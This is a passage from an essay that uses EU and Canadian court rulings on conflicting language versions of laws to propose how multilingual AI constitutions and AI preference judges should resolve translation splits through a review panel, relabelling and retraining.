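| German | auf ihren Namen ausgestellter Gutschein | a coupon issued in their name |
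| Dutch | op naam gestelde bon | a coupon issued in their name |
| French | bon individualisé | an individualised coupon |
| Italian | buono individualizzato | an individualised coupon |

Germany issued coupons attached to a stub with the beneficiary's name and address. Erich Stauder, who was entitled to the butter as a disabled war victim, objected to revealing his name to the shopkeeper. A court in Stuttgart asked the European Court of Justice whether requiring beneficiaries to reveal their names was compatible with the general principles of Community law.

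The court first had to find out what the decision required. As *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Stauder, Case 29/69* (European Court of Justice, 1969) sets out, it reasoned as follows:

1. The decision applied to all member states and had to mean the same everywhere, so the court could not read one version in isolation. It had to consider the authors' intention and aim in the light of all four versions.
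2. The most liberal reading should prevail if it was enough to achieve the decision's aims. The authors could not have meant to impose stricter obligations in some member states than in others.
3. The drafting history supported this reading. A committee that reviewed the draft had proposed removing the requirement to show a name, and the preamble indicated that the Commission meant to accept the change.

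The court concluded that the decision neither required nor prohibited names on the coupons. A numbered coupon would satisfy it, and on this reading the decision did not threaten anyone's fundamental rights.

A majority vote among the language versions could not have settled the case, because they split two against two. The Commission said it had overlooked the German and Dutch versions when it drew up the final texts. If it had also overlooked the Italian one, a majority vote would have upheld the mistake. The Commission corrected the German and Dutch versions in July 1969, after Stauder had sued, and backdated the correction to February.

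The preference for the liberal reading is harder to apply to a constitution. In Stauder's case, a looser rule relieved the beneficiaries and still prevented most abuse. A privacy principle, however, affects people with competing interests. If the judge reads "personal information" narrowly, a user gets more help finding Marta, but her sister Elena loses some protection.

### What equal authority costs the reader

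The 1982 judgment in *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* concerned when a country's highest court may decide a point of European law without asking the European court. According to the judgment, all versions are equally authentic, so interpreting a provision "involves a comparison of the different language versions".

The EU now has 24 official languages, and Van der Jeught (2025), in *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law*, calls the duty to compare every language version of a law an unreasonable burden on national judges. The EU Court of Justice relaxed this duty in its 2021 *Consorzio* judgment. National judges need not examine every version, but they must take account of differences they know about, especially those the parties point out.

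Van der Jeught is mainly concerned with people who trusted the version in their own language. Dirk Endendijk, a Dutch cattle farmer, tethered his calves with a rope. The Dutch text of the rules referred to chains, but other versions used general words such as "tether". In 2008 the European court held that a rope counted too, so Endendijk had committed an offence. The Dutch court decided not to fine him. Legislators did not correct the Dutch text until 2015.

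Canada's Supreme Court resolved a similar mismatch differently. The Canadian constitution gives the English and French versions of federal laws equal authority. In *R. v. Daoust* (2004), the English definition of a money-laundering offence included anyone who "otherwise deals with" the property, while the French had no such catch-all. The court looked for the meaning both versions shared, which was the narrower French one, and checked that it fitted Parliament's intention. The same approach might have acquitted Endendijk, since a chain is one kind of tether. Courts that accept equal authority can still decide in opposite ways, so adopters who make several versions equally binding also have to state how to resolve differences.

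Overriding one language version of an AI constitution is less harsh than doing so in criminal law, because nobody is fined for relying on the overridden version. But people who read and voted for that version would still get a model that follows a different rule.

### What an AI judge can and cannot take over

An AI judge can easily compare language versions, a task that national judges find burdensome. Labelling 1,000 preference pairs under 24 versions takes 24,000 judgements. Comparing the labels instead of the wording can also reveal a difference that a lawyer reading two plausible sentences would miss, but only if the difference affects this particular judge's labels. A court can wait for a party to point out a discrepancy, but Elena will never see the preference pair that mentions her, so the comparison has to be routine.

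An AI judge is a poor substitute for the rest of the court's work. The European Court of Justice used the committee's proposal to work out what the coupon rule was for. A judge given only "Choose the safer response" has no such record unless the developer adds the translators' notes to the prompt, and even then it may misapply them. The court's ruling also settled the meaning for every later coupon, whereas an AI judge's reasons for one label have no effect on the next pair, because the model starts again from the prompt each time. It may resolve the ambiguity of "juste" sensibly for one pair and the other way for the next, so a lasting answer requires a change to the text.

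Majority voting across languages doesn't provide this either, since it produces a label for each pair and leaves the wording unchanged.

### A rule for splits

The division of labour could look like this:

1. The constitution lists the binding versions and names a panel that decides when they differ. The panel has at least one fluent reader of each binding language and includes people from outside the company.
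2. The judge labels a test set under every binding version. Where all versions agree, the developer accepts the label.
3. The developer sets aside close calls and groups the remaining splits into patterns, as in the routine for bilingual readers. The panel receives examples of each pattern, along with the participants' original statements.
4. Each panel member first writes down which response should win according to the version they read best. This limits the advantage of the language in which the panel meets.
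5. The panel decides what the principle means, publishes its reasons and amends every version that needs it.
6. The judge relabels the affected pairs under the new text, and the developer retrains the preference model if it has already learned from the old labels.

The last step follows treaty practice. Under Article 79 of the Vienna Convention, a corrected text replaces the faulty one from the beginning, unless the states decide otherwise. The states first receive notice of the proposed correction and a deadline for objecting. Participants in a consultation could receive the same. Van der Jeught recommends a "red flag procedure" to correct known errors within a reasonable time. A constitution could give the panel a month to do this and keep the disputed pairs out of training until then.

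Unanimity becomes harder with every added version. If each of seven translations changed 10% of the English labels independently, all eight versions would agree on only 48% of pairs (0.9⁷ = 0.48). The real share is probably higher, since flips tend to fall on the same close pairs. Even so, a developer should not apply the unanimity rule to a whole training set. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons would need about 1.5 million judgements under eight versions, and too many pairs would end in a split. It is more practical to test each principle on a few hundred pairs, amend the text until the remaining splits are mostly noise, and then label the full set under one version. The adopters should choose that version openly, though by then the choice should matter little.

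### Different labels that communities chose

The court in *Stauder* assumed that the decision was meant to set the same rule everywhere. This was reasonable because the decision had one author, and it is equally reasonable when people in several countries adopt one constitution together. The assumption doesn't hold if German and Korean participants each adopted their own text and knew that the two differed.

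Schilling (2010), in *Beyond Multilingualism*, attributes differences between language versions of European laws to fallible translators and to the "ruses of politicians". Van der Jeught also mentions that legislators sometimes need an ambiguous text to reach a compromise. Such an ambiguity can remain in a law until someone goes to court, but an AI judge resolves an ambiguity in its constitution every time it labels a pair. It may resolve it one way in German and another in Korean, although neither German nor Korean speakers chose the result.

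The panel can distinguish these cases by repeating the reader test from before ratification and finding out how each community adopted its text.

| What the panel finds | Likely explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of both versions choose the same response, but the judge's labels differ | The judge misreads a version or falls back on a default | Reword the principle or change the judge |
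| Readers of the two versions choose differently, but both groups agree once they learn what the principle was meant to do | Translation error | Correct the faulty version and relabel |
| The groups still disagree, and they adopted one common principle | The wording hid a real disagreement | Ask the participants again |
| The groups still disagree, and each knowingly adopted its own text | Legitimate difference | Keep both texts and publish the difference |

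Only the case in the last row justifies training on different labels. The panel can decide what participants meant, but it should not be able to classify a disagreement as a legitimate difference, because the participants should decide whether two communities have different rules.

Some principles are better suited to local variation than others. A rule on how formally the model should address older users mostly affects those users, so German and Korean speakers could reasonably adopt different versions. Privacy is harder because the rule also protects people outside the conversation. Suppose a Spanish community decides that a workplace open to the public is not personal information, while a German one decides that it is. If someone asks in Spanish about Elena, who lives in Leipzig, the Spanish text would allow the model to reveal where she works, though she had no say in that rule. For principles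 that protect third parties, adopters have good reason to insist on one common rule, or at least to apply the stricter text when versions differ.
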